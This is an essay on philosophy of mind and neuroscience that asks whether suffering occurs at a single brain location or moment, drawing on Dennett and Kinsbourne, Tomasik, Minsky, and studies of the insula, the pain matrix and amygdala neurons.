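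Pain can also last longer than a decision. Someone with toothache can judge a long series of numbers, each of which occupies the central stage for about half a second. If the pain also had to occupy that stage, it would have to stop during each decision and return afterwards. People might not notice these gaps, since Zylberberg and colleagues cite evidence that participants in these experiments fail to notice how slow their second response is. But this is an extra assumption, and none of the experiments on distraction tested it.

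On the opposing view, experience consists only of what gets through the bottleneck. A related experiment offers some support. When a second target closely follows a first and is then followed by a strong mask (another image that interferes with it), people often cannot report having seen the second target at all. With a weaker mask, they see it but process it late. Zylberberg and colleagues take such findings to link serial processing with conscious report. Zheng and Meister go further and call the apparent richness of a visual scene an illusion, because dinner guests who close their eyes can describe very little of the table. Dennett would add that once we have explained what information does in the brain, we have no further experience to explain.

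The dinner test measures only what the guests retained after their eyes closed, and they may have experienced more than that, so it is not decisive. The same problem arises when a person notices at the end of a film that their shoulder has been aching. It may have ached all along without their attending to it, or the ache may have begun when they noticed it, and the impression that it had lasted for an hour may be a reconstruction. Defenders of the serial view can accept the second reading, which implies that distraction relieves suffering and doesn't just stop people from reporting it. They have more trouble with newborns if the serial stage is Dennett's virtual machine, which depends heavily on learned habits. They would have to argue that the innate part of its design is enough for suffering, or conclude that newborns do not suffer.

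Even if the opposing view is right, it supports only part of the claim that suffering is a single computation. There might be only one pain, or one pain at a time, that gets through. But Zylberberg and colleagues expect the neurons that trigger productions to be widely distributed across the brain, so a pain that got through would still come from many neurons in many places.

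## The case against a single place or moment of suffering

Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) argued in *Time and the observer* that the brain has no single point where all the signals for an experience meet and become conscious on arrival. If there were such a point, a pain that comes from many neurons in many places could still have a single beginning, when their signals arrived there. Their examples come from vision and touch, but the argument applies to any experience, including pain.

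René Descartes thought that signals from the senses met in the pineal gland, which sits on the brain's midline and is not one of a pair, and passed from there into an immaterial mind. Hardly any scientists still believe in the immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think that many still believe in the meeting point, a place where "it all comes together" and where the order in which signals arrive is the order in which the person experiences things. They call this imagined place the Cartesian theatre and the belief in it Cartesian materialism.

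### A race without a finish line

The brain takes longer to process light than sound. Ernst Pöppel found that people press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds later for a light than for a sound, which is roughly how long sound takes to travel ten metres. People should therefore respond at about the same time to a flash and a bang produced together ten metres away. But the experience presumably occurs before the button press, somewhere between the sense organs and the muscles. Suppose that the flash reaches one region of the brain before the bang does, while the bang reaches another region before the flash. We can't say which came first in the brain as a whole unless one of those regions determines the timing of the experience.

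The brain can also work out the order of events when signals about them arrive in a different order. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, fifteen days after negotiators in Belgium had signed a truce. In Dennett and Kinsbourne's example, a commander in Calcutta hears about the battle five days before he hears about the truce. The letters are dated, so he can tell that the truce came first without rereading them in the right order. Similarly, a signal from the toe takes longer to reach the brain than one from the forehead, but the brain would waste time if it delayed every forehead signal in case a toe signal was on its way.

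Their alternative is the multiple drafts model. Many specialised circuits process the input at once, so one may detect that a spot is red while another detects where it is. Once a circuit has detected something, no inner observer has to examine the result again. The circuits keep revising one another's results for some hundreds of milliseconds, and several versions of events can exist in different parts of the brain at the same time. No version is definitive, and what people report depends partly on when someone asks them.

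### The colour phi experiment

When a small spot lights up briefly and another lights up nearby soon afterwards, people see a single spot that moves. Films depend on this illusion, which psychologists call phi. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two spots had different colours. Kolers and von Grünau (1976) tested this, with the second spot starting 200 milliseconds after the first. When a red spot came first and a green one second, people reported that the red spot moved towards the other position and abruptly turned green about halfway. They could mark with a pointer where the colour had changed.

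The brain can't register a green spot before the green light comes on. Yet people seem to see the spot turn green partway through its movement. One explanation is that the brain delays the experience of the red spot until it has registered the green one, makes up the movement in between, and then lets the person experience the whole sequence. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this account Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, because the person accurately remembers something that was staged. On the rival account, the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, and a fraction of a second later the brain replaces that memory with one of a moving spot that changes color. They call this account Orwellian, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites history.

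Timing people's responses may not decide between the accounts. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe a test, without reporting that anyone carried it out, in which people press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. They expect that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, so the press would have begun before the brain had registered the green spot. This result would seem to favour the Orwellian account, since the person was apparently responding to a red spot they had already experienced. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain started the press unconsciously, before the person experienced anything.

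A real dispute about touch ended in the same stalemate. Benjamin Libet argued, from experiments in which he stimulated the cortex directly, that a touch on the skin needs up to 500 milliseconds of cortical activity before the person feels it. Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a similar stimulus. On average they took 358 milliseconds, and she concluded, after allowing time for speech, that the cortex must have done enough by 200. Libet replied that people can start to say "go" unconsciously. (Dennett and Kinsbourne also thought little of Libet's data, which came from very few subjects and which nobody had replicated.)

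Touch has an illusion that resembles colour phi. If a machine taps someone's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times higher up, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps, the person feels a series of evenly spaced hops up the arm. Even the second tap seems to land above the wrist. But if the machine stops after the five wrist taps, the person feels all five at the wrist, so where a tap seems to fall depends on taps that come after it. People also feel pain at places on the body, so it would be surprising if pain were never revised in this way.

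The Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of colour phi describe the same events in the brain and the same reports and memories. On either account, the person could not tell from the inside which one was true. The accounts differ only in whether the brain made its revision before or after the experience began. Dennett and Kinsbourne infer that there is no fact about which happened, and therefore no exact moment at which the experience began.

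### Could there be a fact that nobody can find?

That inference is the most disputed part of Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument. Several commentators accused them of verificationism, the view that a claim nobody could ever check is neither true nor false. But a particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or didn't, even though no evidence will ever show which.

In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to these commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) also ask exactly when the British Empire learned of the truce. Different officials heard at different times between 24 December 1814 and the middle of January 1815. If we knew when each of them heard, we would have all the evidence, but we still couldn't give a more exact answer, because the Empire was nothing more than its people and institutions. They say that a person is likewise nothing more than the processes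 in a nervous system, so "exactly when did I become aware of it?" has no exact answer either. This is a better argument than the one from undecidable experiments, but it assumes that an experience is nothing more than what the various parts of the brain do, and many of their opponents reject that.

One critic, the philosopher Michael Lockwood, argued that nothing in Dennett's evidence requires anyone to abandon Cartesian materialism, and that the multiple drafts model fails to do justice to qualia, the felt qualities of experience. In his view, the model made no progress on the traditional problem of how mind relates to body. Applied to pain, his complaint would be that a complete list of pain's effects on a person still leaves out how it feels. In *Living on the Edge*, Dennett (1993) replied to Lockwood and seven other critics, denying that his theory reduces experience to beliefs and judgements.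 He gave pain as an example, writing that its disruptive effect is not a judgement but is among the most important things that make it pain. A defender of qualia will probably reply that disruption is just another of pain's effects.

In *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) start from Dennett's concession that the special medium in which contents become conscious might be spread around the brain. They say a Cartesian materialist needs a definite onset of consciousness, which could happen in many small theatres just as well as in one large one. They then argue that Dennett assumes, without defending it, that the brain can explicitly encode something without the person experiencing it. If encoding something is the same as experiencing it, a neuroscientist with good enough instruments could settle the colour phi dispute. The Orwellian account is right if the visual cortex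 encodes a still green spot before it encodes a moving one, and the Stalinesque account is right if it never encodes a still green spot.

The drawback of O'Brien and Opie's proposal is that it implies people experience everything their brains explicitly encode. They admit that, on the standard view, the brain encodes far more than anyone experiences at a given moment. They think their proposal becomes plausible if the brain works like a connectionist network, in which many simple units process information together, rather than like a conventional program, which manipulates symbols. Nociceptive signals, which can lead to pain, occur even in patients under anaesthesia, so O'Brien and Opie would have to say either that these signals don't amount to explicit encoding or that the patients feel something. But their argument does show that a widely distributed experience could still have exact beginnings.

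Even if Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the uncertainty they describe lasts a few hundred milliseconds at most. They insist that experiences are real events, which we can time and locate as precisely as events of that sort allow. On their view, a migraine that lasts from noon until six has no exact first millisecond, but it certainly began around noon. Their argument has more force for a brief stab of pain, which might be over before the brain had settled on one version of it.

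### The tack, step by step

Brian Tomasik, who wrote the tack essay at Reducing Suffering, applies Dennett's conclusion to suffering. The table lists all 24 of his steps, with the theorists, if any, who would put the start of conscious pain at each:

| Steps | What happens | Who would put the start of conscious pain here |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A person buys a map to learn where Eritrea is, drops a tack while hanging it and steps on the tack three days later | Nobody |
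| 5–12 | Nerve endings in the foot fire, and neurons pass the signal to the brain | Nobody, in Tomasik's survey |
| 13 | Sensory networks produce an assessment of damage | Nobody, in Tomasik's survey |
| 14 | The assessment spreads through much of the brain | Global workspace theorists |
| 15 | It joins with representations of the foot and of oneself | Higher-order theorists, who think that consciousness consists of thoughts about one's own experiences |
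| 16–17 | Speech regions produce "Ouch, my foot!" | Those who tie consciousness to speech |
| 18–22 | The brain stores a memory, learns, plans movements and starts a stress response, all in parallel | Nobody, in Tomasik's survey |
| 23–24 | The person removes the tack, nurses the foot and gives up tacks | Economists who look only at choices |

Theorists who emphasise recurrent processing, in which later stages feed signals back to earlier ones, would probably choose somewhere around steps 14 and 15.

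Tomasik warns that he may have a few details of the neuroscience wrong, and some are. He writes in step 11 that chemical messengers cross the gap between two neurons inside small sacs called vesicles, but the vesicles release the messengers on the near side, and the molecules drift across by themselves. Steps 7 and 8 describe a neuron that collects inputs on its branches and adds them up before it fires. Many neurons in the brain work this way, but the first one in a pain pathway produces its electrical pulse near its ending in the skin and sends it along one long fibre to the spinal cord. He also omits the spinal reflex that can begin to lift the foot before the brain has planned anything. And an injury to the foot often hurts in two waves, one sharp and one dull, because some fibres carry signals much faster than others. None of this damages his argument, and the two waves slightly support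 it, because they mean that the signal from the tack has no single time of arrival.

Tomasik thinks we can't find the step in the brain where suffering happens by asking which steps people need to report pain. A patient who cannot speak may gesture, one who cannot gesture may move their eyes, and some patients in a vegetative state can answer questions by thinking of particular things in a brain scanner. Each new method expands what counts as a report. Brain-wide broadcast may also look more special than it is, because researchers test speech, memory and deliberate thought, which all need it. He compares equating suffering with broadcast to saying that travelling between states is the same thing as driving on the highway. Nearly every such trip includes a highway, but also packing the car and finding the destination.

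He therefore considers several ways to distribute moral weight over the steps. The weight could all go to one cut-off point, cover a longer segment, or follow a curve that peaks around steps 14 and 15 and tapers off on both sides. It could also be spread equally over the whole sequence, so that the breaking of the skin matters as much as the broadcast in the brain, though he expects few people to accept that. He favours giving weight to a series of steps as a whole, at least while the information is most widespread and other processes are first responding to it. He notes that if the curve never quite reaches zero, we have to care a tiny bit about the firing in the foot.

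The essay is discursive, but we can set out its main argument as two premises and two conclusions:

1. No single component of the process is sufficient for pain.
2. The neural operations in the process differ from one another only in degree.
3. So any sharp line between the operations that are suffering and the rest is arbitrary.
4. So we should spread moral weight over a stretch of the process.

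Tomasik supports the first premise with imaginary machines. A program that prints "I'm in pain!" is not in pain, and neither is a simple device that pulls tacks out of its feet. A richer program might have a network of concepts in which "tissue damage in foot" activates "pain". But unless that activation leads to stress, avoidance and so on, we might as well call the second concept "Node #24819". He compares these components to brush strokes, none of which is a painting. For the second premise, he starts with a broadcast to the whole brain and then considers smaller and smaller ones. A coalition of neurons may affect only its own neighbourhood, and a reflex may go no further than the spinal cord. Even a single neuron receives inputs for and against firing, and when it fires it "broadcasts" the result to the neurons after it. He sees no point in this series where the nervous system starts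 doing a new kind of thing.

### Minsky's cascade

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky's theory of suffering would explain why no single step contains it. In *Prolonged Pain leads to Cascades*, a section of *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he says that severe, lasting pain starts a cascade of changes in the mind. The pain makes the person want to get rid of it. If they can't, it takes up more and more of the resources they would use for other goals, until they can hardly think about anything else. In his example, Joan has hurt her knee and is trying to finish a report, but she drops her pen, sets out for the medicine shelf and has to sit down again. He suggests that much of the torment comes from losing the freedom to choose what to think about.

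On this theory, suffering takes time and involves much of the mind, so it doesn't occur in a single neuron or at a single instant. Minsky quotes the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall, who called the idea of a pain centre "pure fiction" unless virtually the whole brain counts as one. He also suggests that people with pain asymbolia, who recognise pain but don't mind it, may have lost whatever starts the cascade.

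Minsky admitted that such cascades were hard to demonstrate at the time, and hoped that better brain scanners would reveal them. Meanwhile, he offered the complaints of people in pain as evidence. These show that severe pain disrupts people's lives, but not that the disruption is the suffering rather than one of its results. His theory also leaves out some suffering in the broad sense, such as a pinprick, which feels bad for a moment without disrupting anyone's plans. Nor is disruption enough for suffering. As Tomasik concedes, an obsession with solving a problem can also push aside a person's other goals, and it needn't feel bad.

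### Testing the argument for spreading weight

Probably no single component is sufficient for pain, but this supports a much weaker conclusion than Tomasik needs. A whole password opens an account, yet no single character opens it even slightly. If suffering is like a password, a process missing one component contains no suffering, whereas if it is like a painting, a process with fewer components contains less suffering. The imaginary machines don't help us choose between these analogies, because on both of them an isolated component is not a case of ordinary human pain.

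One of Tomasik's judgements counts against extending the curve to the foot. He says that if someone stimulated the brain's damage-assessing network directly, with no injury, the event would seem just as bad. If the event is no less bad without the firing in the foot, that firing contributes little or nothing when there is an injury. He could reply that its contribution is too small for us to notice.

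The premise about differences of degree is more doubtful. Water molecules attract and collide with one another both above and below the freezing point, but however gradually we cool water, it still turns to ice at a particular temperature. Similarly, neurons might all do roughly the same thing while their network changes suddenly from one state to another. Some workspace theorists claim that brain-wide broadcast begins with such a jump, which they call ignition. If so, Tomasik's series of smaller and smaller broadcasts may have a gap, because a healthy brain would spend little time in the states between local and global activity.

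The commentator Clark made a similar objection to Dennett and Kinsbourne. He said that researchers might yet discover a functional property that a content must have to become conscious and that puts experiences in a definite order. In their reply, Dennett and Kinsbourne agree that something must distinguish conscious events from the others, and suggest that a content becomes conscious when it joins a temporarily dominant pattern of activity in the cortex. They think there is no principled answer to how long it must stay there or how dominant the pattern must be. They also claim that if someone found a property with a sharper onset, nobody could give a reason to treat it as the mark of consciousness.

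Critics of a single place or moment of suffering are right to ask for a reason to draw the line at one point rather than another, but the claim that nobody could give one seems too strong. Suppose that memory, deliberate control and the ability to report a pain all appeared together at one transition in the brain, and that nothing comparable happened at any other. A line drawn there would be much less arbitrary than a line drawn anywhere else. It might still mark only the point at which people gain access to a pain they were already feeling, so it would not settle the question. But whether any sharp line is arbitrary, as Tomasik concludes, depends on what researchers find in the brain, and he can't establish it from the general similarity of neurons.

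Even if there is no sharp transition, it doesn't follow that everything near the boundary counts a little, let alone everything on the way to it. There is no exact minute at which dusk becomes night, but noon is not slightly night. Similarly, it might be indeterminate whether suffering begins at step 14 or step 15, but definite that it doesn't begin at step 5. Choosing the height and width of Tomasik's curve also looks as arbitrary as choosing a cut-off. In practice, though, a small mistake about where to put the curve changes our verdicts only a little, while a small mistake about where to put a sharp cut-off can turn full moral weight into none.

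Uncertainty may be a better reason to spread the weight. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that broadcast is enough for suffering and a 40 per cent chance that suffering also requires the self-representation of step 15. They should then give a process that stops after step 14 an expected weight of 0.6 times that of the full process. They would arrive at something like Tomasik's curve while believing that the process either contains suffering or does not. Tomasik, however, doesn't think there is a hidden fact about whether a process contains suffering.

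### Is suffering a matter of definition?

Tomasik thinks that the choice of steps is partly a decision about what to care about, and that scientists who believe they are debating theories of consciousness are really debating definitions of it. Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute objects in *Against Functionalism* (2017) that this view makes disagreements about suffering impossible to settle. Johnson was criticizing the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik co-founded to study how to reduce suffering.

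Johnson asks us to imagine someone who says that "gnireffus" ("suffering" spelled backwards) is the worst thing in the cosmos and that we must prevent it, but that there is no objective way to tell what has it. We would hardly know what the person wanted us to do. Max Daniel, then the institute's director, replied that the concept of a table also has fuzzy edges and nobody finds this a problem. Johnson answers that "table" works because we use it in familiar surroundings, while the institute wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and even video game characters, where ordinary usage gives little guidance.

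Johnson's best example is a disagreement about animals between Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both think that minds are a matter of computation. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky is confident that they don't, because they lack higher-order reasoning. Johnson says that if there is no fact about what suffering is, the two can only compare intuitions. He adds that it is dangerous to believe both that suffering must be eliminated by almost any means and that each of us may define it, because the two beliefs together could justify anything. Johnson expects every experience to correspond to a precise mathematical object whose symmetry determines how pleasant the experience is, but he admits that nobody yet knows whether this is right.

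Johnson also quotes Tomasik's answers. Tomasik says some definitions of consciousness are better than others, just as some definitions of justice or virtue are. A good one should fit our feelings of empathy, principles against discrimination and what we learn from cognitive science. He thinks "consciousness" names a cluster of similar things and not a single property, but denies that this makes suffering matter less. Johnson replies that if people's views will converge as the science improves, there must be some objective truth for them to converge on.

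Johnson's objection shows that Tomasik's view has an unwelcome consequence, but not that the view is false. There may be disputes about suffering that no discovery could settle. Views could still converge because people share feelings of empathy, though people with different feelings might then converge on something else. But Dennett and Kinsbourne's work supports Tomasik less than his essay implies. They argued that there is no fact about whether an experience began a fraction of a second earlier or later, but they regarded themselves as realists about the experience. Whether a dog with a broken leg suffers at any time during an afternoon is a different sort of question, and nothing in the colour phi experiment suggests that we may answer it by choosing a definition.

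## Where pain is found in the brain

In the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of patients who were awake during surgery, but he could not convincingly locate a "pain cortex". No one has done so since, according to Mano and Seymour (2015), in *Pain*. Researchers have identified regions that respond to painful stimuli and have a fair idea of how signals reach them. They have also tested a man who lost several of those regions and still feels pain. This is strong evidence against the claim that suffering happens in a single region of cortex, but it is less clear what it implies about the process that realises pain.

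### From the spinal cord to the cortex

Signals from an injury travel up the spinal cord along several pathways. Some lead to the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain that relays signals to the cortex, and others lead to clusters of neurons in the brainstem. *Supraspinal Mechanisms Underlying Ocular Pain* (Pondelis and Moulton, 2022) describes the usual division of the later stages into two systems. The lateral system runs from the side of the thalamus, where neurons form a map of the body, to the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and the posterior insula, part of a region of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. This system supposedly handles pain as a sensation, including its location and intensity. The medial system runs from parts of the thalamus nearer the midline, which contain no such map, to the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the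 cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere. This system supposedly handles pain affect.

If this division were right, we would know roughly where to look for the suffering in pain, but the evidence is mixed. Pondelis and Moulton reproduce some evidence for it from scans, in which people's brain activity differed depending on whether they attended to how unpleasant a pain was or to where it was. But Mano and Seymour think the division has not held up well. People find it hard to rate a pain's intensity separately from its unpleasantness, and many of the regions respond to much besides pain. The two systems are also not anatomically separate. Chen (2023), in *Hierarchical predictive coding in distributed pain circuits*, describes a direct connection from the somatosensory cortex, in the lateral system, to the anterior cingulate cortex, in the medial one. Altering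 the activity of this connection in animals changed their aversive responses to pain.

Recordings from inside the brain suggest that sensory and emotional signals start separately and quickly join. *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula* reports on ten people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in their brains. Signals arrived along two parallel routes, one through the thalamus and one through the brainstem, with little or no interaction between them. In less than a second, activity in the anterior insula was synchronized with activity in both the posterior insula and the amygdala.

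*Entangled brains and the experience of pains* (Hardcastle, 2024) describes a similar result from scalp electrodes. During prolonged heat pain, a fast rhythm in the sensorimotor cortex fluctuated in time with a slow wave from the insula and cingulate cortex, and this coupling lasted longer when the pain did. Both results fit the idea that pain is one integrated process with several starting points. However, the activity of two regions can also become synchronized because a third region drives them both, and neither result shows that pain begins when the regions become coupled.

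### Predicting pain from a brain scan

Functional MRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons. A typical decoding model multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight and adds up the results to predict how much pain the person will report. Researchers set the weights using data from some people and test the model on others.

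In *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed*, Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022) used such models to compare how much information about pain different amounts of brain tissue carry. They pooled 11 studies in which 376 people rated the pain of heat on an arm or leg. They built their models from seven studies and kept the other four for a final test. The most local models could each use only one of 486 small regions. Others could use a single network of regions whose activity fluctuates together when people are at rest. Two "multisystem" models each covered about 30 per cent of the brain, and the last model used all of it.

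Of the 486 regions, 51 could each predict pain on its own. None stood out, and the best region varied with the group of participants. The multisystem models were 20 per cent more accurate than any single region or network, and using the whole brain gave no further advantage. But the best region still captured 81 per cent of the signal that the whole-brain model captured. In the four studies kept for the final test, the original whole-brain model predicted pain no better than the original model of the best region. When Petre and colleagues built new models from those four studies, the whole-brain model was again more accurate.

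Several brain systems seem to be needed to decode pain intensity, but it does not follow that several are needed to realise pain. Suppose that two regions each carry the level of pain plus random noise, and that the noise is independent between regions and varies as much as the pain does. Predictions from one region would then correlate with pain at 1/√2, or 0.71, and predictions from the average of the two at 1/√1.5, or 0.82, which is about 15 per cent better. This improvement would appear even if one region realised the pain and the other only received a copy of the result.

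Petre and colleagues found weak evidence that different regions carry different information. People who expect a strong pain tend to report a stronger one, and only some of the larger-scale models captured a significant part of that effect. However, the single-region model may have missed it for lack of statistical power.

### Two influences on one pain

An experiment by Woo and colleagues, which Mano and Seymour's article introduces, gives better evidence that no single known system accounts for pain. The experiment used the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of activity across many brain regions that Wager and colleagues identified in 2013 as a marker of physical pain. Participants received heat at various temperatures. On some trials they also tried to make the pain better or worse by imagining it differently, and their attempts were effective.

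Both the temperature and the mental effort changed how much pain people reported, but through different parts of the brain. The signature became stronger with hotter stimuli and hardly responded to the mental effort. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions usually associated with reward, rose when people reduced their pain by thinking about it differently and did not depend on the temperature.

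So neither system alone tracked the pain that people reported, which depended on both. Mano and Seymour think pain most likely emerges from coordinated activity in a network. They also admit that a single region might combine the two influences without present scanners being able to pick it out. A third possibility is that the mental effort changed how people used the rating scale as well as how much pain they felt.

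If the brain does combine the two influences, Chen's review suggests how. On the theory he favours, called predictive coding, the brain constantly compares incoming signals with its own predictions. A neural circuit that receives a signal x₁ from the body and an expectation x₂ from elsewhere in the brain settles on

x = x₁ + [ξ₂ / (ξ₁ + ξ₂)] (x₂ − x₁)

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ stand for how precise each source is. Say that the signal suggests a pain of 8 out of 10, the person expects a 4, and the signal is three times as precise as the expectation. The expectation then has a quarter of the total precision, so the result is 8 + ¼ × (4 − 8), or 7. On this theory, the pain presumably corresponds to the 7 and not to the 8 or the 4.

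On this theory, pain has no single location, because Chen thinks circuits at several levels of the brain each make such a calculation. He proposes that the cingulate cortex and the insula act as a hub that coordinates them. But he describes much of the theory as speculative, and says nobody knows whether the pain network needs coordinating or is completely decentralised.

### The case for the posterior insula

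The best candidate for a single pain region is the dorsal posterior insula, the upper back part of the insula. It receives signals from the spinal cord by way of the thalamus and responds early to painful stimuli, and the size of its response often correlates with how much pain people report. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* lists these reasons and adds that epileptic seizures in the area can cause pain.

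Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and a small current through an electrode can produce a sensation. According to *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain*, the insula and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex are the only areas of cortex where researchers have produced pain this way. Pain is a rare response across the cortex as a whole. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a series of 164 patients in which 60 of 4,160 stimulations (1.4 per cent) were painful. Pain is more common when the insula is stimulated, and *"First pain" in humans* cites a study of 14 patients in which stimulation produced pain at 17 of 93 sites there (18 per cent).

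The most detailed map so far comes from a preprint by Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026), *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*. They stimulated the insula in 50 patients and counted a sensation only if it was repeatable, grew with the current, and never occurred when they pretended to stimulate. Fifteen patients felt pain or heat, and 78.5 per cent of these responses came from the dorsal posterior region, where the sites formed a rough map of the body. Neighbouring sites could produce different sensations, such as pain at one, painless warmth at another and tingling at a third.

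The link between posterior insula stimulation and pain is more local than a diffuse network would lead us to expect, but it does not show that the stimulated tissue realises the pain. Even if stimulation reliably caused pain at this site alone, the site might only be a trigger, because the rest of the brain is still working and activity may spread within a second to wherever the pain occurs.

Researchers also disagree about whether the dorsal posterior insula is specific to pain. Davis, Bushnell and colleagues (2015) argued in *Evidence against pain specificity in the dorsal posterior insula* that it is not. Segerdahl, Mezue and colleagues (2015) replied in *The dorsal posterior insula is not an island in pain* that its role is nevertheless fundamental. The paper on nociceptive field potentials supports Davis's group, since according to its title the electrical responses were not specific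 to nociception. *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* gives some support to Segerdahl's group, because tasks that did not involve pain activated Wager's signature but none of them activated the dorsal posterior insula.

Damage to the posterior insula has inconsistent effects. *"First pain" in humans* cites patients who, after such damage, could tolerate pain for longer but began to feel it at the same point as before. In other patients, damage to the posterior insula and the tissue around it has caused severe pain where there was none.

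### Pain without the insula or the anterior cingulate

Most of the patients in those studies had damage on only one side, so the insula on the other side might have taken over. This explanation does not apply to a man Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) call Roger in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. When he was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, measured across both sides of his brain.

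At 55, Roger put a hand in circulating water at 0 °C on four days, continuously rating how intense the pain was on two of them and how unpleasant it was on the other two. His ratings peaked at 10 out of 10 on three days and 8.7 on the fourth. He kept his hand in the water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and cried out more than healthy people usually do. He reported hardly any pain when the water was at 33 °C, although nobody had told him which temperature to expect. He also understood the difference between pain and being bothered by it, giving the example of pricking his finger for diabetes tests, which is painful but has to be done.

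Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala are not necessary for the suffering in pain, and may do more to regulate it than to produce it. Their evidence comes from one man, Roger, and the comparison group was much younger, with an average age of 29. A small piece of his left anterior insula also survived, though an earlier study suggested that it had lost its connections to the rest of his brain. These limitations cast some doubt on whether Roger feels more pain than other people, but they give little reason to think he feels none.

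A more serious difficulty is that Roger's brain had 27 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues think it probably did, but they argue that if other tissue could take over, the lost regions were not necessary for pain. That is correct, but those regions may still have helped produce pain before the infection.

Roger has lost the dorsal posterior insula on both sides and still feels pain, which rules out any theory that only this tissue can realise pain. His case also counts against the idea that pain always needs Chen's hub. The surviving regions that might realise his pain include his brainstem, thalamus and most of his somatosensory cortex. Feinstein and colleagues scanned him to find out which of these respond when he is in pain, but he moved too much for the images to be usable.

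### The pain matrix in people born without pain

Researchers often call the regions that respond to painful stimuli the pain matrix. It usually includes the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex. Because these regions respond reliably to pain, and often more strongly when the pain is worse, some researchers have inferred pain from activity in them. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* mentions two such inferences, that patients in a minimally conscious state can feel pain and that social rejection shares neural mechanisms with physical pain.

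Activity in the brain regions known as the "pain matrix" does not show that someone is in pain if those regions respond just as much to other things. A few people are born unable to feel pain because a mutation disables a sodium channel in their sensory nerves, although their sense of touch is normal. In *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two such people and four others of similar age while applying a sharp stimulus to the skin. The two with the mutation felt no pain, while the four controls rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average, according to Health Imaging. The stimulus activated the pain matrix in all six people.

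Tor Wager, who led the work on the pain signature, objected in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that the study had not isolated the part of the activity that goes with pain. He would have increased the strength of the stimulus and compared how the activity changed in the two groups. He also thinks a pattern of activity across the matrix can be specific to pain even if no single region is. With only two pain-free participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. But it shows that a person can have activity across the pain matrix without feeling pain.

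Patterns are more specific than regions, as Wager says, but they still misclassify many cases. Petre and colleagues tested their models on 18 other studies, six of pain and 12 of unpleasant images, difficult mental tasks and the like. The best model correctly classified 79 per cent of the painful cases and 79 per cent of the others. If it were used on 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in pain, it would correctly identify 79 of the 100 but also pick out 189 of the other 900, so about 70 per cent of the people it picked out would not be in pain.

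### Could a small group of neurons be the seat of the badness?

Most of this evidence concerns the intensity of pain, or pain in general. If brain damage could remove the unpleasantness of pain but leave the sensation, the location of the damage might help show where the unpleasantness arises. People with pain asymbolia seem to have this kind of loss. Norman Geschwind suggested in 1965 that damage to the insula might cause asymbolia by cutting the sensory cortex off from regions involved in emotion. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six people who had asymbolia soon after strokes that damaged the insula on one side. But the damage often extended into neighbouring tissue, and Feinstein and colleagues say that no study has replicated the result. Roger still minds pain very much, although he has lost nearly all of his insula.

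The evidence from surgery is also weaker than it first appears. In a cingulotomy, a surgeon destroys part of the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve pain that has not responded to other treatment. Early reports said that patients still felt the pain but were less distressed by it. Most of these studies had poor controls and judged success mainly by whether patients could stop taking opiates. In a later study, most patients said their pain had improved mildly a year after the operation. They dwelt on it less but still had significant pain. Only two studies measured patients' responses to painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patients rated the stimulus as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

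These findings may be compatible. A patient might worry less about a pain that has lasted for years and still find a hot probe very unpleasant. On Minsky's theory, the operation might weaken the cascade of effects that follows a lasting pain without changing the pain that starts it. That would help the patient, but it would not mean that the unpleasantness of pain arises in the anterior cingulate.

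Experiments on mice have found a much smaller candidate, a group of neurons in the basolateral amygdala. Corder and colleagues (2019), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, recorded from this region in freely moving mice and found that a distinct group of neurons responded to painful stimuli. When they silenced these neurons, the mice made less effort to protect themselves from pain, but still detected the stimuli and pulled away by reflex. The mice's anxiety and responses to reward did not change. After a nerve injury, even a light touch activated the same neurons, and the mice came to treat such touches as painful. The neurons' activity therefore seems to track how unpleasant a stimulus is to the mouse, not just how damaging it is.

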